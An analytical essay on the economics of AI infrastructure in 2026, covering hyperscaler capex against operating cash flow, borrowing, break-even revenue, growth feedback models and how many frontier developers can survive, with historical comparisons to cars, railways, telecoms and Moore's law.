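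Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in before it invests any of it. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent a little over a third of this cash on capex from 2018 to 2021, and 45 per cent from 2022 to 2025, according to calculations by India's ICICI Bank reported by NDTV Profit (2026). The bank projects 90 per cent for 2026 and 104 per cent for 2027. It expects capex of $1,069 billion in 2027, which implies a cash flow of about $1,028 billion. That would leave a shortfall of about $41 billion before the companies pay dividends or buy back shares.

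The trend is steeper than that projection. Epoch AI (2026) fitted exponential curves to the five companies' filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex paid in cash grew by 70 per cent a year and operating cash flow by 23 per cent, so the ratio of capex to cash flow rose by about 38 per cent a year. On these trends, capex overtakes operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

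Recent results fit that date. In the year to September, Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion, $42.4 billion less than it invested, as Financial Express' *Amazon Q3 operating income jumps 61% to $28.1 billion* (2026) reported. UA.News' *Alphabet reports $9.07 billion negative free cash flow* (2026) shows that Alphabet also invested more than its operations brought in, a few months earlier than Epoch AI's trend implied. Oracle spent 174 per cent of its operating cash flow in its last fiscal year, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). On Epoch AI's trend, Microsoft would not reach 100 per cent until 2028.

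All five companies are still profitable, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its expected life. If a company buys $60 billion of chips and expects them to last six years, it subtracts $10 billion a year from its profits. If they last only three, it should subtract $20 billion. Hyperscalers assume five or six years, while critics such as the investor Michael Burry argue for three or four. FactSet (2026) found that rental and resale prices for older chips support the longer estimate, though today's shortage is keeping those prices high. Computing equipment will make up about 60 per cent of capex in 2026, up from 43 per cent in 2022, so companies will have to repeat a larger share of their spending every few years just to maintain capacity.

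### What borrowing changes

A company that borrows to build data centres has to convince lenders as well as its board, and it owes interest whether or not the data centres earn anything. The hyperscalers' new debt equalled 9 per cent of their capex in fiscal 2024 and 32 per cent in the year to mid-2026, according to FactSet. The five companies sold $121 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Bank of America data cited in *The Crossover* (scenarica, 2026). ICICI Bank put their borrowing so far in 2026 at $220 billion, and estimated that all AI companies would borrow $489 billion to $570 billion in the year.

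ICICI Bank also warned that AI borrowing could exceed the US government's net borrowing at 20- to 30-year maturities, which was $424 billion in 2025. This seems to compare AI debt of every maturity with only the longest government bonds. About 23 per cent of hyperscalers' bonds are very long-term. At that share, $500 billion of AI debt would include about $115 billion of very long-term bonds, roughly a quarter of the $424 billion.

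The whole US market for new investment-grade corporate bonds is a better comparison. ICICI Bank expects it to pass $2 trillion in 2026. The table below starts with capex and operating cash flow both at $800 billion in 2026 and projects them forward at Epoch AI's two growth rates.

| Year | Capex, $ trillion | Operating cash flow, $ trillion | Gap, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
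| 2027 | 1.36 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 2028 | 2.31 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| 2029 | 3.93 | 1.49 | 2.44 |

Investors could probably cover the gap in 2027. The gap in 2028 would equal about half of this year's entire bond market, and the gap in 2029 would exceed the whole market. After 2028, capex can therefore stay on trend only if cash flow grows much faster. The consensus forecast of roughly flat capex from 2027 keeps spending close to cash flow, so forecasters may believe that the companies won't borrow much more than they do now. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan's strategists think debt markets are approaching their capacity and that the industry will need $2.9 trillion of equity over five years, mostly from the hyperscalers' own cash.

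Most hyperscalers still have room to borrow. FactSet found that four of the five owe no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Oracle owes far more, and in July S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk. Debt ratios leave out about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that are not yet on the five companies' balance sheets. Alphabet has also raised equity, with an $84.75 billion share sale in June.

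Developers with a much shorter record can borrow too, if their suppliers help. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits when Google's chips sell, backs $30 billion of the debt. Most of the backed debt pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the $4.5 billion without backing pays 8.5 per cent and ranks behind the rest for repayment.

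Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers' growth. The deals support that conclusion for the next year or two. They are weaker evidence that finance would hold up in a downturn, because only 13 per cent of the money in the largest deal came from lenders without Broadcom's support. A slump in demand for AI would hurt Broadcom's own business just as lenders called on its guarantee.

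Anthropic has since gone public. It expected to receive $104.8 billion after fees from its share sale and a separate sale to seven technology companies, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). It has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to the filing reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Spent at the third-quarter rate, just under $10 billion by Epoch AI's count, that sum would last more than 22 years, so Anthropic is evidently planning for a far larger business than it has now.

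### The revenue needed to break even

JPMorgan estimates that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $40 billion to build and needs about $11 billion of revenue a year to break even. If the world has 129 gigawatts of such capacity by 2029, the owners will need about $1.4 trillion a year. The bank puts the corresponding spending by customers at about $3 trillion. Some gap between the two figures is reasonable, because a developer that rents computing power also has to pay for staff and research.

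Other data support the figure of $11 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a gigawatt at $38 billion up front, higher than the rough $30 billion Epoch AI has used elsewhere, plus $0.9 billion a year to run. Annual revenue of $11 billion would leave $10.1 billion a year for investors. Over five years, that would repay the $38 billion with a return of 10 per cent a year, even if the site were worthless afterwards. If the chips or buildings lasted longer, less revenue would be needed.

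An earlier JPMorgan estimate, reported in *AI infrastructure demands $650 billion in annual revenue for viable returns*, was much less demanding: $650 billion a year would give a 10 per cent return on more than $5 trillion of investment. That works only if the average asset lasts about 15 years, or longer once running costs are included. Buildings can last that long, but most of the money now goes on equipment that companies write off in five or six years. Costs have also risen. JPMorgan's latest forecast of $7 trillion for 151 gigawatts comes to $46 billion per gigawatt, which would raise the revenue required per gigawatt to nearly $13 billion.

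In the earlier estimate, $650 billion was 0.58 per cent of world output, which implies world output of about $112 trillion. Customer spending of $3 trillion would be 2.7 per cent of that.

### What AI earns now

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cited an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August. To reach $3 trillion in 2029, the market would have to grow about 2.5-fold each year for three years. Some of the businesses that would have to produce that growth are growing faster than this, and others much more slowly.

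| Business | Revenue, July to September 2026, $ billion | Growth factor from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17.0 | about 12 |
| OpenAI | 10 | nearly 3 |
| Amazon's cloud business, AWS | 46.0 | 1.39 |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | more than 2 |

The Anthropic, Amazon and Google figures come from the companies' own reports. Anthropic's growth factor is calculated from its totals for longer periods. OpenAI's figures come from an anonymous source quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Adding the rows together would count some money twice, because Anthropic and OpenAI pass much of their revenue on to cloud companies. The two developers' figures also aren't fully comparable, because when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its share.

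You and Bye found that the two developers' combined annualized revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. They suggested that coding agents may have crossed a threshold of usefulness late in 2025, much as ChatGPT did in 2022. If so, growth could soon slow as the new customers' usage levels off. Another surge would depend on better models becoming useful for new kinds of work.

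Revenue growth shows signs of slowing. Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 140 per cent from the first quarter to the second and by 47 per cent from the second to the third, though the slower rate would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The company had told investors to expect $70 billion by the end of December, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Two flat months are too few to establish a plateau, but OpenAI would need to grow 40 per cent in December to meet that projection.

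The two companies also differ in how much they depend on investors. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic's was $0.6 billion. Anthropic's net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of its net losses this year reflect changes in the value of financial contracts such as convertible notes.

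Cloud revenue is the hyperscalers' main return on their data centres. The combined cloud revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon grew by 38 per cent in the year to the second quarter, about half as fast as capex, according to Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill* (2026). Part of the lag is unavoidable, because a data centre earns nothing while it is being built. Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, which would be an acceleration but is still well below the growth in its spending.

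### How long developers can outgrow the industry

Finance limits the total amount of computing power. Frontier developers can grow faster than the total for a while by taking a larger share, and Josh You of Epoch AI worked out in May 2026 how long that could last. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic hold 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple what they use each year, while the world total triples. After t years their share is

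share = 20% × (4/3)^t

In this naïve illustration, the two companies' share of the industry doubles in 2.4 years, reaches 80 per cent in 4.8 years and would pass 100 per cent in 5.6. Their growth has to slow to the industry's rate before then.

The starting share also looks about right. Epoch AI estimated in September that the two companies had 2.93 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. You estimated that about 16 million were operating worldwide, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use, which would make their share 18 per cent. With a six-month delay, it would be 24 per cent.

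The growth rates are less certain. Anthropic's filing supports an estimate that its spending is growing about fourfold, since its computing and infrastructure costs rose by 329 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold, which could buy from 2.4 to more than 4 times the computing power, depending on prices. World growth now looks slower than You's assumed rate, because sales of new computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024 and growth in the total stock should settle towards the same rate.

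| Developers' yearly factor | World's yearly factor | Years for share to double | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.6 |

The limit would come sooner if the world's computing power grew more slowly, and later if the developers' did. No two companies are likely to reach 80 per cent, because Google and Meta keep much of their computing power for themselves. It makes more sense to count all five leading developers, which together had about 38 per cent at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadrupled each year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it by early 2028. If the world total instead tripled each year, which is You's figure, they would reach that point in spring 2029. These are the latest dates to which such growth could continue, because reaching them would require other customers,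 who hold long contracts, to give up their chips.

Developers would keep growing after that point, but their computing power could keep quadrupling each year only if the whole industry's did too. If a dollar buys 49 per cent more computing power each year, total spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year, much faster than the 70 per cent growth that already strains the hyperscalers' cash flow.

### Seventy per cent a year until 2031

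Even if AI capex grew by 70 per cent a year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $1.7 trillion in 2028, $2.9 trillion in 2029, $4.9 trillion in 2030 and $8.4 trillion in 2031. The 2031 figure is 7.5 per cent of today's $112 trillion world economy, or about 5.6 per cent of world output in 2031 if output grows by 5 per cent a year in dollars until then. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, so AI would account for between a fifth and a third of all investment. At the same rate, AI capex would exceed world output in 2036 or 2037, which is impossible in an economy that grows at anything like its present pace.

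The arithmetic doesn't rule out capex of $8.4 trillion in 2031, but it is less clear who would buy the output. Total capex from 2027 to 2031 would be about $18.9 trillion. At JPMorgan's ratios, data centres that cost that much would need about $5.2 trillion of revenue a year, and AI's customers would have to spend about $11 trillion a year. That $11 trillion is a tenth of today's world output and more than 50 times what customers now spend on generative AI.

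### How AI could pay for its own growth

The reply to this argument is that world output need not stay on its present path. If AI takes over more of people's work each year, output rises and there is more money to spend on AI. You and Bye describe a similar loop inside the industry, in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue buys more computing power, and the computing power is used to make better AI.

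Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, turns this reply into equations. It has three linked parts. In the first, investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and algorithms, which together raise effective compute. In the second, effective compute determines what share of the economy's tasks AI can do. The third is a model of economic growth in which people and AI do tasks to produce output, and investors decide how much of that output to reinvest in AI. They invest more when they expect AI to automate more work, and this investment feeds back into the first part.

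The model also contains brakes. Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and very rapid increases in investment are costly because factories and building firms can't expand overnight. Tasks that AI cannot do hold back the rest of the economy as well. Suppose every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and AI takes over a share f of them at negligible cost. Workers move to the remaining tasks, and output rises by a factor of

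1 / (1 − f)

Automating half of all tasks then doubles output, however cheap the AI becomes. Automating 90 per cent raises output tenfold.

This simplified formula, which is much cruder than GATE, gives a rough idea of how much work AI would have to automate to cover a bill of $11 trillion a year. Automating a tenth of the world's tasks would add 11 per cent to output, or about $12 trillion. That would just cover the bill if AI companies captured almost all of the gain, but competition usually leaves much of it with customers. If AI companies captured a third, AI would have to do about 23 per cent of the world's work, including physical work, within a year or two of 2031.

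GATE's weak point is the link between effective compute and automated tasks, because nobody has measured how much computation it takes to automate most jobs. The model produces explosive growth if users set that requirement low and an ordinary investment boom if they set it high. It is therefore better for showing what follows from an assumption about automation than for predicting when automation will happen.

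### How much AI research AI already does

Automated research matters more here than most other kinds of automation because it would speed up the loop directly. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46 per cent without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code that serves models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year, so computing costs offset some of the saving in human effort.

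Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate was based partly on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also said in its filing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to the company's code in September.

These percentages overstate how much faster research goes. The formula for automated tasks also applies to a laboratory. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and at no cost, and people still had to do the rest, research would go 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic was higher, at about two times, though its range includes 1.35. Even if AI writes 90 per cent of the code, research does not go ten times faster, because someone still has to choose the experiments and wait for the chips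 to run them.

The trend in AI's share of the work is harder to dismiss than its current level. If that share rose from 26 to 80 per cent, the same formula would give a fivefold speed-up, with most of the gain coming near the end. In November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel predicted something like this, with AI matching the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel based the prediction largely on how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

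Ege Erdil, who helped to build GATE, was more cautious in a debate that Patel published two weeks later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself until it surpasses every human expert, before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Such views differ partly over how far mathematics resembles other work. A computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing an idea for training a model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and most jobs have no automatic check. If full automation arrives in 2040, AI companies would have to pay for the data centres of 2031 from an economy that still relies heavily on human labour. That is possible, since automating a quarter of the world's work is far short of automating all of it.

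### When growth levels off, continues or speeds up

A small model of the industry's loop separates the outcomes. Let g be the factor by which purchases of computing power grow in one year. Suppose companies spend a fixed share of AI revenue on computing, and revenue rises by ε per cent for every 1 per cent increase in computing power. Next year's factor is then

g′ = p·a·g^ε

where p is the yearly improvement in price-performance and a is growth in revenue from all other causes, such as better algorithms or wider adoption. The table starts from the recent factor of 2.5, with p at 1.49 and a at 1, which means no help from other causes.

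| Effect of computing power on revenue | Growth factors in the next three years | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 1.49, 1.49, 1.49 | Flat spending; growth only from better chips |
| ε = 0.5 | 2.36, 2.29, 2.25 | Exponential growth by a factor of 2.2 |
| ε = 1 | 3.7, 5.6, 8.3 | Faster than exponential, until chips or power run out |

Spending levels off if customers have little use for more computing power, or if lenders refuse to cover the years between paying for a data centre and earning from it. It grows exponentially if revenue rises by a smaller percentage than computing power and chips keep getting cheaper at a steady rate. Better algorithms make spending grow faster if they bring in new customers, but could slow its growth if developers use them to serve the same customers with fewer chips. Faster-than-exponential growth requires revenue to rise at least in proportion to computing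 power, or AI to speed up research so much that *a* itself keeps rising.

The combined computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic grew four- to fivefold in 2025, and their combined revenue grew 4.7-fold. Those figures alone imply an ε of about 1. But the true value is probably well below 1, because better algorithms and the spread of coding agents also raised revenue, and higher revenue paid for more computing power as well as resulting from it. If ε were 0.5 and other causes contributed nothing, spending would grow by about 50 per cent a year, slower than the recent 70 per cent but much faster than the consensus forecast for 2028.

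## Economic theory and earlier industries: how many developers can survive?

The number of companies spending on AI could fall even if total spending keeps growing by 50 or 70 per cent a year. A larger market can support more developers only if it grows faster than the cost of competing at the frontier, which also rises every year.

### Profit divided by the cost of staying at the frontier

Let P be the gross profit that all developers together earn in a year, meaning their revenue minus the cost of running models for customers. Let F be the amount one developer must spend each year on research, training and staff to stay at the frontier. If N developers all cover their costs, each earns at least F, so together they earn at least N·F. That sum can't exceed P, so

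N ≤ P/F

Suppose P is $60 billion and F is $6 billion, so ten developers can cover their costs. The table shows how many could do so in later years under two sets of growth rates.

| Year | P doubles yearly, F grows 3.5-fold | P grows 3.5-fold yearly, F doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 17 |
| 2 | 3 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 53 |
| 4 | 1 | 93 |
| 5 | 0 | 164 |

In the middle column, the surviving developers' combined spending rises from $60 billion to $900 billion in four years, while nine of the ten disappear. By year five a single developer would need $3.2 trillion from a market that yields $1.9 trillion, so F would have to grow more slowly. In the right-hand column, the number of developers the market could support grows exponentially, by a factor of 1.75 a year, to 164. The calculation does not show whether that many capable teams exist.

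Recent growth rates look more like the right-hand column. The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing bills are each roughly tripling in 2026. The two companies' annualised revenue rose 3.5-fold in eight months, but revenue isn't gross profit, and OpenAI's revenue has been flat since September. If P only doubled in 2027 while F kept growing at its current rate, the market would move to the middle column within a year.

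The present level of P/F is harder to estimate. Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst interviewed in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, put spending on generative AI outside China at $110 billion in the year to June 2026. The higher estimate quoted earlier was an annual rate approaching $200 billion in August. If, as a guess, half of this money is left after the cost of serving customers, P is between $55 billion and $100 billion. Taking F as half of a developer's planned computing bill for 2026 gives $25 billion for OpenAI and about $10 billion for Anthropic. P/F is therefore between about 2 and 10. Five developers currently hold most of the frontier's computing power, which is consistent with this range, but the range is far too wide to show whether the market can support all five.

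### What the simple model leaves out

The limit applies only to developers that have to cover their costs from AI revenue. Investors are still covering OpenAI's losses, and Google and Meta can pay for research with advertising revenue. So the number of developers can stay above P/F for years, as long as someone is willing to cover the shortfall.

P also depends on how many developers there are. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes the market as close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until prices barely cover the cost of serving a customer. In the extreme case, a second developer's entry could eliminate the profit it would need to survive.

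Lower prices increase usage, but perhaps not by enough to maintain developers' profits. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies business purchases on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and on Microsoft's cloud. It estimates that a 1 per cent price cut raises the use of a model at a given provider by slightly more than 1 per cent in the short run. If the figure is 1.1 per cent and serving costs start at half of revenue, a 10 per cent price cut raises usage by 12 per cent and revenue by 1 per cent, but gross profit falls by a tenth because serving the extra usage adds more to costs than to revenue. Total usage across the market probably rises by less, since some of the extra usage comes from customers who switch providers.

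Developers also partly choose F. A developer that expects a larger market has reason to spend more on its next model, and its rivals then have to match that spending or fall behind. Growth in P can therefore raise F and leave the number of developers unchanged.

### The case for concentration

Training a model costs a great deal before the first customer arrives, while serving each customer costs comparatively little. A developer with fixed costs of $5 billion and ten million customers must recover $500 from each, while a rival with the same costs and one million customers must recover $5,000. Korinek and Vipra add that one model can edit text, check code and plan holidays, so its owner can spread the cost over many products as well as many customers.

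Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where years of losses ended with one or a few survivors. Network effects contributed strongly to that outcome, but they are much weaker in AI, because a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. Korinek and Vipra see a different danger, that AI could speed up research more at the leading company than at its followers. If AI doubles the leader's research speed and makes a follower's 1.35 times as fast, the gap widens each year by about eight months of progress at the old pace, unless the follower can copy what the leader finds.

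Feedback from data could also lead to monopoly, a risk that Hagiu and Wright (2025) discuss in *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy*. *Contested Ground* (2025), a study of early competition in generative AI, summarises the mechanism from their earlier work: more users generate better data, which improve the service, and the leader becomes hard to displace even by a better product.

There is little evidence that this loop is strong in generative AI. Harvard D3, a research institute, reported in its summary of *Contested Ground* that conversations with AI are so complex that developers struggle to turn them into automatic improvements. ICLE, a policy centre sceptical of antitrust intervention, found few empirical studies of data network effects in any industry. The returns to data may also diminish. If every tenfold increase in data brings the same gain, a follower with a million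 useful conversations needs 9 million more for the next gain, while a leader with 100 million needs 900 million more. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans's result that followers can benefit when returns diminish fast enough.

OpenAI's experience counts against the strong version of the theory. It had a large lead in users in 2024, yet Anthropic's revenue was 70 per cent higher than OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026. The loop may still operate within a field such as programming, where Anthropic now collects much of the data.

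Control of scarce inputs seems the more serious barrier. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue in *Old Moats for New Models* that the market will probably concentrate even if knowledge leaks to competitors, because incumbents control the complementary assets (the infrastructure and capabilities an entrant needs to use that knowledge). Five hyperscalers own about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which fits this argument. So far, though, they have mostly chosen to rent it to their rivals.

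Some consolidation has already happened without formal mergers. Inflection trained one of the four largest models of 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff and paid $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models was an important factor in all three deals.

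### The case for continued entry

Predictions that frontier AI development would become concentrated have a poor record. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models that outscored the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

Entry has been even faster further from the frontier. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of developers with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, close to the OECD's estimate of a doubling every eleven months. Most of the entrants specialised in open-weight models, and some only modified other companies' work. The number of developers with closed models hardly changed. The number of companies that run models for customers grew even faster, from 27 to 90, and more than 20 of them sometimes offered the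 same open-weight model.

Following the frontier takes much less compute than leading it, because effective compute there grows about 30-fold a year. A developer that knows the current methods can match a year-old frontier model with a thirtieth of the compute used for today's. Staying half a year behind, which is roughly the lag of the best open-weight models, takes about 18 per cent (1/√30). Followers learn the methods from published models, from staff they hire and from distillation.

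The trouble is that following also pays badly. Open-weight models on OpenRouter cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of similar ability, and they never accounted for as much as 30 per cent of the tokens. Even at 30 per cent, if the price gap applied throughout, they would bring in only about 4 per cent of the money:

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.04

A developer could thus spend nearly a fifth of what the leader spends to compete for a twenty-fifth of the revenue. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and a follower can earn money in other ways, but many of these entrants probably need a sponsor or another business.

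Using models as good as the best of 2023 now costs about a thousandth as much, according to Demirer and colleagues. That lets small companies build products they couldn't have afforded before, but it destroys the income of anyone still selling models at that level. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes an economic model in which customers with simple needs move to cheap open models while the most demanding stay with premium ones. The premium seller's best response is to cut prices for the customers in between, which leaves the entrants with the least valuable part of the market.

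Developers have a better chance of surviving in specialised markets. On OpenRouter, programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, while people used much weaker ones for translation and role-play, and no model led in every use. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025. New models in Anthropic's Sonnet family mainly took usage from older Sonnets. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes a workshop where researchers likewise heard that new models rarely draw demand from other developers' customers. If AI is several markets, each has its own P and F, and adding the markets together understates how many developers can survive.

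A government subsidy of S a year to the industry raises the limit to (P + S)/F. Korinek and Vipra list large programmes for chips, including more than $50 billion in the United States, €43 billion in Europe and $47.5 billion in the latest Chinese fund. If F grew 3.5-fold a year, a fixed subsidy that covered one developer's entire F of $10 billion in 2026 would cover only 8 per cent of it in 2028. States can much more easily afford a national developer that stays half a year or a year behind the frontier.

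### Why companies stay, and why they leave together

New industries often attract far more companies than they can support. Beraja and Buera (2025), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, explain this with a model in which small, high-cost companies stay in business for the chance of becoming large. At any moment a small company may hit on an innovation that lets it produce at scale. If it is the only small company left, its value is

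J = (π + λ·J_large) / (r + λ)

where π is its yearly profit, λ the yearly rate at which such innovations arrive, J_large the value of being large and r the discount rate, which reduces the value of later profits.

Suppose a developer loses $1 billion a year, with λ at 0.1 and r at 0.05. If success would be worth $30 billion, the company is worth (−1 + 0.1 × 30)/0.15, or about $13 billion, and its owners should keep paying. If a rival succeeds first and the value of success falls to $8 billion, the company's value drops to about minus $1.3 billion and its owners should close it, even though its annual losses haven't changed. Success becomes worth less to every small competitor at the same time, so one company's success can push many others out.

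How abruptly companies leave depends on how much larger the winners become. In the model, extreme differences in scale produce a burst of entry followed by a sudden shakeout. With smaller differences, companies leave gradually, and their number can rise and fall several times before a sustained decline begins. A fall in the number of AI developers over a year or two would therefore be poor evidence that a shakeout had begun.

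Beraja and Buera compared 155 digital and AI industries in the United States, using data on venture-backed companies. In almost all of them, the number of active companies had peaked only recently. In the median industry, a large company (at the 90th percentile) was about 40 times the size of a small one (at the 10th), compared with 33 times for carmakers when their number peaked. In the model, this suggests a sharper shakeout than the carmakers had. The measurement is crude because the data put companies with 300 employees and 9,000 employees in the same size group. The data also leave out the AI divisions of companies such as Google.

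### Cars and tyres

*Time Paths in the Diffusion of Product Innovations* (Gort and Klepper, 1982) traced the number of producers of 46 new products. It described a common sequence in which a few pioneers attract a wave of entrants, the number of producers levels off, many leave, and the industry settles down. Klepper and Kenneth Simons later studied several American industries in more detail. The approximate numbers below draw on their work and on other historical counts.

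| Industry | Before the peak | Peak | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US carmakers | a handful in the mid-1890s | 275 in 1909 | 44 in 1929, 9 in 1941 |
| US tyre makers | 10 in 1906 | 275 in 1922 | 130 in the late 1920s, 50 in 1936 |

The peak number of carmakers depends on which firms are counted. A trade almanac that Beraja and Buera digitised has a peak of only about 55 because it misses many small firms, but the rise and fall look much the same.

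Neither shakeout came from a lack of demand. American factories built about 125,000 passenger cars in 1909 and about 4.5 million in 1929, an average increase of 20 per cent a year, while five in six carmakers disappeared. Klepper's explanation resembles the fixed-cost argument for AI. A cheaper production method is worth more to a company that makes more cars, so large companies invested more in better methods and cut prices, which made small companies unprofitable.

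This comparison holds best for the dozens of small AI developers. The frontier group has about five members, already fewer than the American car industry had after its shakeout. In its early decades, the car industry also had no government determined to keep a national producer in business. Its entrants had to build factories, whereas an AI developer can rent computing power.

Earlier industries don't provide a reliable date for a turning point either. The number of carmakers peaked about 14 years after production began. Digital industries have moved faster. Beraja and Buera note that Windows had about 90 per cent of the market for personal computer operating systems roughly a decade after the first systems appeared, and Google took the lead in search within several years. If counted from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, these intervals would put a turning point anywhere from the late 2020s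 to 2036.

### What two investment booms left behind

A shakeout reduces the number of companies while output grows. In an investment bust, spending collapses, as it did in British railways after 1847 and American telecoms after 2000. The table compares both with AI today.

| | Life of the assets | Who paid | Technical change | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Many decades | Private shareholders | Slow | Parliament approved each line |
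| US telecoms, around 2000 | Fibre for decades, electronics for years | Shareholders, bondholders and banks | Fast | A 1996 law opened markets to competition |
| AI, 2026 | Chips three to six years, buildings for decades | Mostly hyperscalers' cash, with growing debt | Very fast | Subsidies, export rules and local bans |

Railway investment peaked in 1847 at about 7 per cent of Britain's national income. Share prices had peaked two years earlier, but spending kept rising because companies had already started building and could demand further payments from shareholders who had paid only part of the share price. By 1850 spending had fallen by well over half. Shareholders lost heavily, but the country kept a network that had grown from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to 6,000. Consolidation took much longer. About 120 companies remained in 1923, when a law merged them into four.

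If capital spending on AI kept growing by 70 per cent a year, it would reach about 5.6 per cent of world output in 2031. Britain's experience shows that a country can invest on that scale, at least briefly. It also suggests that AI spending could keep rising for a year or two after investors lose confidence, because large data centres take a long time to build.

The telecoms boom rested partly on a mistaken belief about exponential growth. Executives and officials repeatedly said that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, a factor of more than 12 a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and a colleague at AT&T found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second. Companies laid fibre to meet the higher rate. Their capital spending peaked at a little over $100 billion in 2000 and roughly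 halved by 2003, and WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002. Most of the new fibre was unused at the time, but it later gave video and cloud companies cheap capacity.

AI chips would be less useful to later companies than the unused fibre of 2001 was. At the recent rate of improvement, a dollar will buy seven times as much computing power in 2032 as in 2027, so chips left idle for five years would be worth very little. Buildings, power lines and generators would keep more of their value, but they account for less than half of hyperscalers' capital spending. However, chips are still scarce, so there is no sign yet of a similar glut. The companies spending the most are also profitable and could survive writing off several years of investment, which WorldCom could not. Companies that are borrowing to invest, including Oracle, are more vulnerable to such losses.

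### Moore's law

One exponential trend in computing did last for decades. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion in 2022. That is a 35-million-fold increase in 51 years, or a doubling about every two years.

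Moore's law's factor of 1.41 a year is modest beside the 2.5 of recent AI chip sales, which would produce the same 35-million-fold increase in 19 years. The larger difference is that Moore's law describes what fits on one chip, so buyers could benefit without spending more. Only the improvement in AI chips' price-performance resembles that, and more than half of the recent growth in AI computing power has come from higher spending.

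Even Moore's law depended on a growing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chipmakers could afford this because each generation of chips opened up new markets, from calculators to phones. Governments also helped, at first by buying chips for the military and recently with subsidies.

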